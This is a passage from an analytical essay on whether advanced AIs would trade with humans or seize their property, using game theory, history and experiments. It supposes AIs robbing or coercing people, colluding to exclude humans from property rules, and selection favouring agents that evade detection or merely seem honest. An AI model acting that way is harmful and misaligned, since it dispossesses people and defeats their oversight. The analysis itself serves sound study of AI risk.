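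Salib and Goldstein add an effect named after the economist William Baumol. As some goods become cheaper, sectors that improve more slowly and still need human labour can take a larger share of spending. Suppose buyers always want one machine-made good with one hour of human service, and each costs 10. If the machine-made good falls to 1 while the service stays at 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from half to 91 percent. Agriculture and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century, and their shares of the economy shrank in this way. But the effect disappears if buyers accept a machine's service instead, and it doesn't help people selling to an AI that wants only primes.

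*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* also argues that people will own the AIs and spend the gains on things that people can make. That spending could support good wages even if no AI wanted to hire anyone. But the argument assumes that people keep what they own, and an agent that chose seizure would take it from them, so it is much stronger for AIs under human control than for the independent agents in the models of conflict.

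### The cost of making a deal

We don't trade with ants, and people who doubt that powerful AIs will trade with us often make this comparison. Ants could do some useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops, or leaving a house in return for a plate of honey, which might cost less than poison. One explanation for why we don't trade with them is that we can't tell them what we want, and they can't understand an offer or keep a promise. AIs and people can talk to each other, so on this view the comparison gives us little reason to expect AIs to ignore us.

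Communication makes trade possible, but it isn't enough. People can tell dogs and horses what to do, but mostly own them instead of trading with them. If we could talk to ants, we might pay them, partly because we can't build anything as small and cheap that does the same work. If an AI could build a better worker than a human, it would have no such reason to pay us, however well we understood each other.

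Even if both sides can talk, a deal may use more resources than it saves. Suppose an AI would use 10 units of resources to do a job itself, and a person would do it for 4. If the AI uses another 7 explaining the job, checking the result and correcting mistakes, hiring the person takes 11 units in total, so the AI does the work itself. This problem gets worse for short tasks as AIs get faster, because they need fewer resources to do the work themselves while people take as long as before to understand instructions.

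Larger contracts can reduce the problem. An AI could pay a company to run a power station for a year and check only how much electricity it received. The company's managers would explain and supervise the work, so the AI wouldn't need to deal with individual workers. People would be selling their ability to organise themselves as well as their labour. They could sell this ability only for work that can run for long periods without the AI's attention.

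### What force would destroy

In the example so far, the agent could use everything it took. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that much of a country's value lies in its population and infrastructure, which an invader can't easily take over. If seizure costs 20 and trade is worth 5, seizure pays only if the agent can still get more than 25 of the original 100 afterwards. The group is safe if at least 75 would be lost with its people's skills, knowledge and willingness to cooperate.

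The survey that Hall cited estimated that about 80 percent of rich countries' wealth is intangible. If a seizure destroyed all of that, the remaining 20 percent would only just cover the agent's expenses, so the agent would do better to trade. But an agent that wants land for solar panels may still prefer seizure, because it doesn't value the intangible wealth that would be lost, such as a law firm's business.

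Owners can also raise the loss on purpose. Salib and Goldstein mention scorched-earth tactics, in which a retreating army burns its own crops to deny them to the enemy. Destroying three quarters of what the agent wants would be enough in this example. The agent has to believe that people would do it, and they might not if the crops were all they had to live on. The agent could also try to disable the means of destruction before attacking.

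Knowledge is harder to destroy or seize than physical goods. An engineer who knows why a power station keeps failing can refuse to explain, or give a false answer that takes months to expose. But once the engineer has told the AI, it can copy the explanation and doesn't need to buy it again. People can therefore sell the AI what they already know only once, like a stock of metal, and they have more to sell only if they keep learning useful things.

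Workers' goodwill can matter every day. Workers who expect fair treatment may report a fault that nobody asked them to look for, which resentful workers might ignore until the machine breaks. An AI that relied on such help would lose it by seizing the power station, even if every worker kept working. It would lose much less if sensors could find the faults just as well.

Future effort doesn't exist yet, so an AI can't seize it, but threats can sometimes force people to provide it. Suppose a willing worker produces 10 units and is paid 4, leaving the AI with 6. A forced worker produces 7 and costs 2 to keep alive and 1 to guard, leaving 4, so the AI prefers to hire. If better surveillance raises forced output to 9 and cuts the cost of guarding to 0.5, forced labour leaves 6.5 and the AI prefers coercion. People therefore have a much better chance of being paid for work whose quality the buyer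 can't easily check, such as noticing problems or having new ideas, than for work that a camera can measure.

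## How property is respected without a court

Most of the owners discussed so far kept their property because they could inflict losses on an attacker or because their future work was worth more than what they held. Many animals instead respect possession because the owner arrived first. A latecomer leaves an occupied territory even when the two animals are equally strong and no authority protects either.

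Biologists explain this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. The players don't have to reason about each other.

### Hawks, doves and owners

In the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two equally strong animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers the loser's payoff by C. A dove retreats if its opponent attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining V or losing C, and two doves share the prize.

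| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose C is larger than V and a share p of the population are hawks. A hawk gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a dove gets (1 − p)V/2. Setting the two equal gives

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V/2 = 0,

which simplifies to p = V/C. If there are more hawks than this, they run into each other too often and doves do better. If there are fewer, hawks do better. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the same share for a population in which anyone may meet anyone else.

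If V is 40 and C is 100, 40 percent of the population are hawks and 16 percent of encounters end in a fight. The average payoff is 12, although everyone would get 20 if they were all doves. But a population of doves wouldn't last, because a lone hawk would get 40 every time.

Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker added differences that both sides can see, such as who arrived first. This allows a strategy called "bourgeois", which is to play hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder. If each player is the owner in half of its encounters, the payoffs are as follows.

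| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Bourgeois | −15 | 30 | 20 |

When everyone plays bourgeois, the intruder always retreats, nobody gets hurt and each player averages 20. A lone hawk wins 40 as the owner but loses an average of 30 by fighting as the intruder, so it averages 5. A lone dove averages 10 because it fails to defend what it holds. Bourgeois is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative does better. In general, a lone hawk gets (3V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 whenever C exceeds V.

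The best-known example is Nicholas Davies's 1978 study of speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The resident won every contest, usually within seconds. When Davies got two males to treat the same patch as their own, they fought for about ten times as long. Later researchers suggested that residents win because they are warmer or more aggressive, in which case the butterflies would be responding to strength rather than a convention.

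Stability alone doesn't determine which convention a group of agents will adopt, because the opposite rule, in which intruders attack and owners give way, is just as stable in this game. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that this rule almost never occurs in nature, and that theorists usually explain its rarity by assuming that owners have some extra advantage, such as valuing the property more. The rule is also impractical, because each newcomer would displace the last and nobody would keep anything long enough to use it.

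### When possession stops protecting the owner

The bourgeois rule fails if the loss from injury (C) is smaller than the value of the prize (V). If V is 40 and C is 20, a hawk among bourgeois players gets 25 on average and they get 20, so hawks spread. Fighting is then the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, as *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* points out. A software agent with good backups may have a low C. The same loss hurts an agent with little in reserve more, and *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* finds that poor players can do better as doves even when V is larger than C.

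Unclear ownership also weakens the rule. Suppose V is 40 and C is 100 again, but in a fraction e of encounters both sides believe they are the owner, so they fight. Bourgeois players then average 20 − 50e. If e is above 0.16, they average less than players in the mixed population of hawks and doves, and if it is above 0.25, doves can invade. It's easy to see who holds a mine, but it may be much harder to say who owns a design that several agents developed together.

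Large differences in strength can override possession. If an intruder would beat a defending owner with probability q, its expected payoff from attacking is qV − (1 − q)C. Leaving gives it nothing, so attacking is better when q is above the break-even probability, C/(V + C). When V is 40 and C is 100, this is about 0.71. An intruder with better odds than that attacks even though the owner was there first, and a weak owner does better to give way.

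The rule of respecting possession doesn't by itself produce trade. An agent that wants zinc leaves the mine to its owner and gets none, even if it values the zinc more than the owner does. The rule makes a sale possible, because the agent knows whom to pay and the owner can show the zinc to buyers without losing it. But the rule protects whoever currently holds the goods. If a buyer takes delivery before paying, the rule protects the buyer, and the seller needs some other way to get the money.

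### Returning favours

In 1981, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton studied one way that cooperation can last without a court to enforce it. Axelrod had invited researchers to submit programs for tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round.

In the neighbours' game, tit for tat deters a player who always grabs if the discount factor d is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent punishment. But a player can also alternate between grabbing and honesty, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − d²). Constant honesty earns 3/(1 − d), which is at least as much only if d is at least 2/3. Tit for tat therefore needs a longer expected future than permanent punishment does, because it stops punishing a player who returns to honesty.

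It can also get started among players who always grab. If d is 0.9, grabbers get 10 from each other. A player using tit for tat gets 9 from a grabber and 30 from another tit-for-tat player. It therefore does better than the grabbers if more than 1 in 21 of its dealings are with other tit-for-tat players.

In tit for tat, each player only has to recognise its partner and remember the partner's last move. This can work in a population of any size as long as the same pairs keep meeting, but it fails if a cheat can return under a new name, which is easy for software.

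### Choosing another partner

A victim who can't retaliate may still be able to leave. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein used the term "biological markets" for systems in which animals choose among partners that offer different goods or services, and the scarcer side gets better terms.

Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish, are the standard example. They prefer the clients' mucus and sometimes eat that instead. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that clients living near a single cleaner chase it when it bites them. Clients that range across several cleaners' territories go to a different cleaner next time, and cleaners tend to serve these clients first. Clients also watch how a cleaner treats others and avoid one that bites.

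With the neighbours' payoffs, a cheat that could replace each lost partner at once would get 5 every period, so losing partners wouldn't deter it. If it had to wait one period for each new partner, it would get 5 only every other period, and honesty would be the better choice if d were at least 2/3.

Among cleaner fish and their clients, partner choice requires clients to notice bad service and know of another cleaner within reach. The group must be large enough to offer alternatives, but a cheat must not be able to keep finding new clients who know nothing about it. The cleaner must also expect honest service to bring future visits, from the same client or from others watching. Even then, partner choice protects only those whom others want as partners, so a fish with no parasites gains nothing by threatening to visit another cleaner.

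### The Maghribi traders

Human traders can learn from each other about a cheat they have never met. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could easily keep some of the money. Greif argued that the merchants hired agents from within their own group and that all refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. Around 1055, after an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

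A simplified version of Greif's model shows why shared information matters. Suppose an agent can steal 100 or earn a wage W in every period, and d is 0.9. A thief loses the job and earns nothing until finding another, with a chance h of doing so in each later period. The agent stays honest if W is at least 100 × (1 − d + dh).

| Chance that a known or unknown cheat finds work each period | Wage needed to keep the agent honest |
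|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

A wage of 10 is enough to deter theft if everyone would hear about it and refuse to hire the thief, but the merchant has to pay as much as the agent could steal if nobody would hear.

This system needs much more information than tit for tat, because members have to learn who cheated and believe the report. The group must be small and stable enough for news to reach everyone, but large enough that losing its business hurts. An agent needs to expect future work from somebody in the group, but not necessarily from the same merchant.

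Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account, arguing that the traders also used courts and that the letters contain little evidence of collective punishment. Greif defended his reading, but the dispute makes the case better evidence that reputation helped than that it could have replaced courts entirely.

In Greif's account, if a merchant had been caught cheating, other members could cheat him without damaging their own reputations. The group also avoided hiring agents from outside, even when it might have profited from doing so. Members could therefore be strictly honest with one another while treating other people by different rules.

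### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees earn little from work, so they care more about whether the locals respect property than about what the locals value. If robots use the same law among themselves as with people, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their savings.

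Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. He argues that the emulations may be reluctant to rob people if both depend on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this argument in a reply to the book and calls it "much weaker than it looks".

Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that the other 49 US states could change the constitution and take Alaska's private and state property, which is worth about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next and would stop investing. AIs that owned property would likewise fear being next if people were robbed. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for state-enforced contracts, this argument doesn't require AIs to want any human work.

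The risk needed to deter AIs from robbing people depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share s of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI with wealth W would then have W/(1 − s). If the robbery also adds a probability r that the AI later loses everything, its expected wealth is (1 − r)W/(1 − s), which is less than W whenever r is larger than s. The added risk would have to exceed 50 percent if people own half of everything, but only 1 percent if they own 1 percent. People who own a small part of a rich economy could therefore be fairly safe, but only if robbing them makes AIs less secure.

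Assadi supports the argument with the collapse of Soviet production under War Communism, a policy that abolished most private property between 1918 and 1921. The policy threatened nearly everyone who owned anything, so it shows that widespread insecurity about property does great economic damage, but not that taking property from one clearly defined group would have the same effect.

### Strict rules inside, none outside

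*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours. A farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and other farmers don't guard their barns against him. The AIs would respect property only if its owner was an AI, a rule the Hawk-Dove game allows. AIs would face a high cost of fighting each other (C) and have a clear convention among themselves, while people might be too weak to impose much of a cost.

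*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines what would stop a majority from adopting this rule. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before the rest find out and punish the plotters. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everybody has more reason to expect another robbery, so those who might be in the next minority should refuse to join. Neither obstacle depends on compassion, so both could also restrain AIs that lack it.

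*Pillage and property* (2006) models a related kind of protection. In its model, any coalition can rob a weaker one without losing anything, but a balance of power can still keep some divisions of wealth in place. Suppose power equals wealth, one agent holds half of everything, and two others hold a quarter each. The large agent could rob either small agent if the other stood aside. But the one that stood aside would be robbed next, so the two defend each other, and together they match the large agent's power.

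Such fears can prevent an attack, though they don't always. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a model in which rivals can join forces to eliminate others and the stronger side always wins. Suppose three rivals hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the power and share the benefits of ruling in the same proportions. The rival with 35 percent refuses to help the strongest remove the weakest, because the strongest would then remove it too.

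*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) adds luck through a contest success function, in which a higher m makes the stronger side more likely to win. If m is 3, the two strongest rivals have a 96 percent chance of removing the weakest, after which the middle one has a 40 percent chance of beating the strongest. Attacking raises the middle one's expected share from 35 to 39 percent, so it joins even though it knows it will have to fight the strongest next. If m is 5, its expected share would fall to 34 percent, so it refuses. The paper finds that stable divisions among three rivals are relatively rare. Its model has no production, so it leaves out the lost investment on which Assadi's argument depends.

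### What makes exclusion costly or cheap

The clearer the line between insiders and outsiders, the easier it is to exclude the outsiders. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious boundary helps potential attackers predict which side others will take, and makes the robbery look like a special case that is unlikely to spread. Separate laws for people and AIs would create such a boundary from the start, while having many kinds of AI, some closely combined with people, would blur it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly advises people to live intermingled with AIs and to use the same institutions to keep peace within each group as between them.

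AIs might also protect the property of everyone who still produces something and cut off everyone who doesn't, as Filan (2026) suggested to Assadi in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi replied that newer systems will eventually make each AI obsolete too, so an AI living on its savings would be in the same position as people. Excluding people is then risky for any AI that expects to outlive its usefulness and cares what happens afterwards. It is much less risky for one that can keep upgrading itself, or whose goals a successor will carry on. Assadi argues that people might be able to upgrade themselves as well, but Filan expects this to be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to modify.

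How AIs judge each other matters just as much. If they have to predict behaviour from past conduct, an AI that robs humans may look like a risky partner. But *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AIs will be able to inspect each other's minds, or to build a third AI that they both trust as an enforcer. An AI could then prove that it robs only humans, and other AIs would no longer worry about its record. Assadi doubts that either method will work this well, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside and one party might hide a flaw in the enforcer.

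The timing of AI development affects all of these conditions. Assadi expects AIs to develop unevenly and work with people for a long time, so AI property would develop under human law. Shares in the same companies and debts between people and AIs would make it expensive to cancel only the human claims. If one system quickly overtook all the others, it would have no other owners to reassure, and Assadi accepts that the argument would then fail. Assadi puts the chance of such a rapid takeoff, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5 to 10 percent.

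AIs with enough political power could also exclude people legally, by raising taxes on land until people had to sell it. Each AI would keep its legal title and could still predict what it would owe, so the tax might alarm the AIs much less than an open seizure. Shared law protects people from this only if the AIs would also owe the tax and couldn't afford it, or if people keep enough influence to block it.

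### Selection and partner choice among AIs

These arguments assume that AIs weigh the consequences of robbing people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition could favour selfish systems even if nobody designs them to be selfish and they never weigh those consequences. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between one version and the next, and differences in how fast versions spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt and copy the ones that perform best.

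In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The less constrained agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and more companies will copy them. If such agents start as 1 percent of the population and leave 5 percent more copies per generation than the others, they become the majority after about 94 generations, which could take very little time for software.

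Partner choice can reverse this. Suppose customers catch some of the rule-breaking agents, and nobody copies those agents again. If the rule-breakers who aren't caught have a 5 percent advantage over agents that follow the rules, rule-breaking declines when customers catch more than about 4.8 percent of rule-breakers per generation. But customers mostly notice harm to themselves, so partner choice favours agents that treat customers well, which may include helping them take other people's property. It also favours agents that are good at seeming honest, which Hendrycks expects to spread for the same reason.

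Whether agents respect property also depends on how companies copy each other. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, players copy whoever did better in their own encounter, and hawks take over completely, even though a population of hawks does badly. With the earlier payoffs, a hawk that meets a bourgeois player averages 5 while the bourgeois player averages −15, so the hawk's strategy looks better. Companies could spread aggressive agents in the same way if they imitate whichever rival has just beaten them. They would be more likely to choose agents that respect property if they compared how agents perform across all their dealings.

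Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect people only while they can still benefit AIs. After that, AIs may become better partners for each other without becoming safer for people. Partner choice would still protect people if AI traders avoided partners that robbed them, as reef fish avoid a cleaner fish they have seen biting another client because it could bite them next. An AI would have a similar reason to avoid such a partner only if robbing people were a sign that the partner might also rob AIs.

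## Evidence from human history and laboratory games

Some societies have kept strict property rules among themselves while taking land from outsiders, much as some writers expect AIs to do. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that no other country had a keener love of property than the United States. Around the same time, the US Army marched the Cherokee off their farms in Georgia. Yet for decades the United States had acquired Native American land mainly by buying it. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why the country went from buying land to fighting for it.

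### Raid or trade on the American frontier

In Anderson and McChesney's model, two groups that claim the same land either negotiate or fight, depending on the losses and effort each would involve. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives examples. Better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them. Clear land rights make bargaining easier, because the buyer knows whom to pay and neighbouring nations accept the sale.

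The historical evidence is a count of treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

The early preference for buying fits the model. The new republic had little money and no standing army, and Native American nations could ally with European powers. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war fought for a few intruding settlers would cost other citizens a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

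Anderson and McChesney give several reasons for the change. Eastern nations farmed land with recognised boundaries, while many nations on the Plains followed bison herds, which made it harder to establish who could sell which land. The government also came to rely on a permanent army instead of local militias. Such an army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", they write in a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. Settlers and railway companies could now get land through wars that other people fought and paid for.

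In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso (2020) state that a group gains from trading if the cost of fighting is greater than the gains from fighting plus the cost of trading. Suppose settlers would gain 600 by fighting, a war would cost 1,000, and negotiating would cost 100. If the settlers pay for the war themselves, trade is better for them by 300. If taxpayers elsewhere pay nine tenths of the cost, the settlers pay only 100 and war is better for them by 600. The taxpayers lose 900 in total, but if there are a million of them, each loses too little to have much reason to organise against the war.

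This account of the army is plausible, but the counts of battles and treaties can't establish it. Battles began to outnumber treaties in the 1840s, which fits the army raised for the Mexican War but is too early to be explained by the army's expansion after 1865. Settler numbers, railways and the location of the frontier were changing at the same time, and there are only about ten decades to compare. The federal government also paid for the land it bought, so settlers could pass on the cost of treaties as well as wars. The army may have mattered mainly because soldiers already on the payroll made each further campaign cheap, while each purchase needed new money from Congress.

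### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

Candela and Geloso test the idea on an unusually peaceful case. For more than a century, French colonists known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada. Historians have found no violence between the two groups, although the Mi'kmaq held good farmland. The Acadians paid almost no taxes and could expect almost no military help, so anyone who started a fight would have had to bear the burden of it. Both peoples made collective decisions by consensus, so a few people who wanted land could not easily drag everyone else into a war.

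In Quebec, by contrast, the colonists benefited from soldiers that taxpayers across the French empire paid for. In 1665, when Quebec had 3,215 colonists, France sent a regiment of 1,200 men, who campaigned against the Mohawk.

The contrast supports the claim that people fight less when they bear the burden of fighting themselves, but Acadia is a single case and was unusual in other ways. The Acadians made much of their farmland by draining salt marshes, so they had less reason to want land that the Mi'kmaq used. The weak state that had kept them from raiding their neighbours also left them unable to defend themselves or their property against a strong state. In 1755 British forces deported most of them.

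### Treaties made under threat

A treaty in Anderson and McChesney's count wasn't necessarily a trade. In 1835, the United States signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who had agreed to move west. The Cherokee Nation rejected it as invalid, but the army enforced it. It appears in the count as a treaty with no battle, although most Cherokee had never consented. The Cherokee had clear land rights, with cultivated farms and recognised boundaries, but these didn't protect them. Gold found on their territory had made the land more valuable to others. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native Americans moved west, and most of the others managed to stay.

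Force also affected the price of land that nations agreed to sell. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion*, find the same incentive in a model where a settler uses some violence before making an offer. In 1851, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, about 6 cents an acre, when the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. The government then failed to make the promised payments, and in 1862 the Santee, short of food after a crop failure, went to war to get their land back.

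Other treaties failed because the United States couldn't or wouldn't control its own citizens. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole US Army couldn't have kept miners off it. This commitment problem arose partly because the government was too weak to enforce its promises. A larger army might have protected the reservations if Congress had wanted it to.

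As power shifted towards the settlers, the terms of agreements got worse for Native nations. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Nations were more likely to cede land once settlers had moved into neighbouring counties, even where few had reached the land itself. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of land agreements, orders and statutes from 1784 to 1911 and found that it became harsher over the nineteenth century.

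Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, and the government then took land by statute or presidential order. These transfers needed neither a treaty nor a battle, so the count omits them. The record as a whole supports the model's prediction that buying declines as fighting gets easier. It also indicates that purchase can gradually turn into seizure through lower prices, broken promises and new laws, long before any war is recorded.

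### Contests and theft in the laboratory

Causes are easier to identify in laboratory games because the experimenter decides what each player starts with and what fighting can achieve. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the claim that poorer contenders fight relatively harder and can gain ground on richer ones.

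People in such games often spend more than theory predicts. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 contest experiments, in which players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, found that spending in the median experiment was 72 percent above the equilibrium level. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and decisiveness is 1, each should spend 25. At 72 percent more, each would spend 43 and expect a net gain of 7 instead of 25. People may overspend both because they love winning and because they misjudge the odds. Software agents might do neither, so these results are a poor guide to how much they would spend.

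Contest experiments usually leave out trade. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, let people specialise in producing goods and exchange them, but also steal from each other at no cost. Some groups came to respect property without outside enforcement. In some versions, players could pay for private protection, but having that option made results worse on average. The successful groups organised themselves, recognised what they could gain from trade, persuaded members that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and visibly kept to the agreement.

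In the laboratory, the chance to buy security didn't reliably create trust. This is a useful check on the fortification models, in which walls that take few resources to build make theft pointless and leave owners better off. But the experiment tested particular forms of protection, so it doesn't show that better defences in general would harm trade.

*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* compares people with simple software agents in a similar economy. The agents responded to how others treated them and made small changes that improved their results. With the same settings, their behaviour matched people's when property was secure but not when theft was possible. In five of six sessions, people developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which each let the other take goods in return, and this exchange crowded out theft. The agents did not develop the convention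 themselves, but once the experimenter made it available, they adopted it and again behaved like the people.

Trade therefore depended on someone inventing a way to do it, as well as on the incentives. An agent may seize goods only because nobody has found a workable way to trade, and it may stop once someone shows it one. Six sessions are too few to estimate how often people would find such a convention elsewhere. The players also could not use theft to gain permanent control of the game.

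In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players give resources away, try to take them, or defend what they had. A contested attempt to take resources cost both sides. Resources arrived at different times for different players, so one might have plenty while another had little. Many players began by taking, but over time they shifted to giving when they had plenty and receiving when they had little, although the instructions didn't suggest this.

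Both experiments ended more peacefully than McBride and Skaperdas's split-or-flip game, where most players chose conflict when they expected the game to continue. In that game, one victory settled the division for every later round. In Kaplan and colleagues' game, players who had lost some resources could still give, take or defend. Players therefore had time to discover that reciprocity works better, and still had each other as possible partners.

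The effects of bad experience can also outlast the conditions that caused it. In another experiment, reported in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed players in three separate villages that needed a good available only abroad. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at building the relationships they needed for long-distance trade. A new court or contract may therefore help people and AIs less if they have already learned to expect theft.

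### Does trade prevent war?

Political scientists have compared trade between pairs of countries with the disputes between them, because experiments with small payments can't establish how governments behave. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer militarised disputes between countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies. Katherine Barbieri used different measures and earlier data, and found more disputes between countries with extensive trade ties.

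Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. Suppose a country's total trade equals 2 percent of its income, and half of that trade is with one neighbour. The country looks highly dependent if we measure the neighbour's share of its trade (50 percent), which is closer to Barbieri's approach. It looks almost independent if we measure trade with the neighbour as a share of income (1 percent), which is closer to Oneal and Russett's.

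Proximity may also explain some of the conflict associated with trade, because neighbours trade more than distant countries do and have more borders and minorities to fight over. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) note in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri didn't control for distance.

Reverse causation is an even harder problem. If countries that trade a lot rarely fight, trade may be preventing conflict, or peace may be allowing trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a militarised dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35 percent, and that recovery takes about 17 years. Their trade with other countries falls little or not at all. Even trade figures from the year before a dispute may be misleading if merchants expected it and had already cut back.

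Martin and colleagues use several methods to separate cause from effect in data from 1950 to 2000. They use trade figures from four years before each possible dispute, and compare the same pair of countries at different times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as distance. They also look for changes in trade that had nothing to do with relations between the two countries. For example, the tariff preferences that Europe gave to poorer countries from 1971 could increase two African countries' trade with Europe without being a response to a quarrel between them.

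Their central finding is that trade between two countries should reduce the risk of war between them, while trade with the rest of the world should increase it. Suppose two neighbours would each lose 10 if war ended their trade with each other. If other partners could replace 70 percent of that trade, each would lose only 3. With less to lose from war, the neighbours have a narrower range of settlements that both prefer to fighting, so a bluff or a mistake about the other side's strength is more likely to start a fight.

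For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they simulated the chance of a militarised dispute in 2000 at different levels of trade.

| Trade with each other | Trade with the rest of the world | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |

Thirty years of growing trade therefore raised the estimated risk for neighbours by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effect was very small. The disputes include displays of force as well as wars, so these figures aren't the risk of a full-scale war. The evidence that two countries' trade with others raises the risk is stronger than the evidence that their trade with each other lowers it. The protective effect was only weakly significant in the main analysis and disappeared in comparisons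 of each pair with itself over time, perhaps because trade data for countries in conflict are poor.

The 1962–2014 study that used changes in air transport costs found more clearly that trade promotes peace, so the statistical evidence leans towards Oneal and Russett's view of trade between partners. But a country that depends heavily on its rival might avoid war by conceding more, as Native American nations did when their alternatives got worse. A more recent model in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) uses observed trade flows to estimate the losses from a war, the chance that diplomacy would succeed and the concessions that would avert war.

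### Trading towns and shareholders

Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compares towns within South Asia instead of whole countries. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean that Hindus couldn't easily copy, so Hindus in port towns gained by working with them. Between 1850 and 1950, these former ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as other towns, even though their populations were more mixed. From 1950 to 1995, they were still only half as prone.

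Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade two centuries before 1850, so the merchants' profits can't directly explain the later peace. Jha attributes that peace to local institutions that developed to support trade and survived after the original advantage was gone. The long gap makes simple reverse causation unlikely, since riots in 1900 couldn't have determined where medieval ships docked. It is harder to rule out that ports differed from other towns in ways that promoted tolerance.

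*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which introduces an interview with Jha, lists the conditions he considers important for preventing conflict. The groups must offer complementary goods or services, the stronger group must find it hard to seize or copy what the weaker one provides, and the weaker group must be able to leave or stop producing. When groups compete in the same trade, the stronger one can gain by driving the weaker one out.

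Jha and Moses Shayo tested another way economic ties might lead to peace in a randomised trial before Israel's 2015 election. They gave some likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade these for up to seven weeks. Compared with the control group, these voters moved towards parties more supportive of the peace process. They were also less opposed to concessions and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

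The assets were assigned at random, so existing support for peace can't explain the difference. Palestinian assets had about the same effect as Israeli ones, which suggests that people don't need a stake in the other side's economy to consider how conflict would harm their own. However, the trial measured votes and attitudes, so it doesn't show that owning these assets would prevent a war.

### Copies, labour and rapid growth

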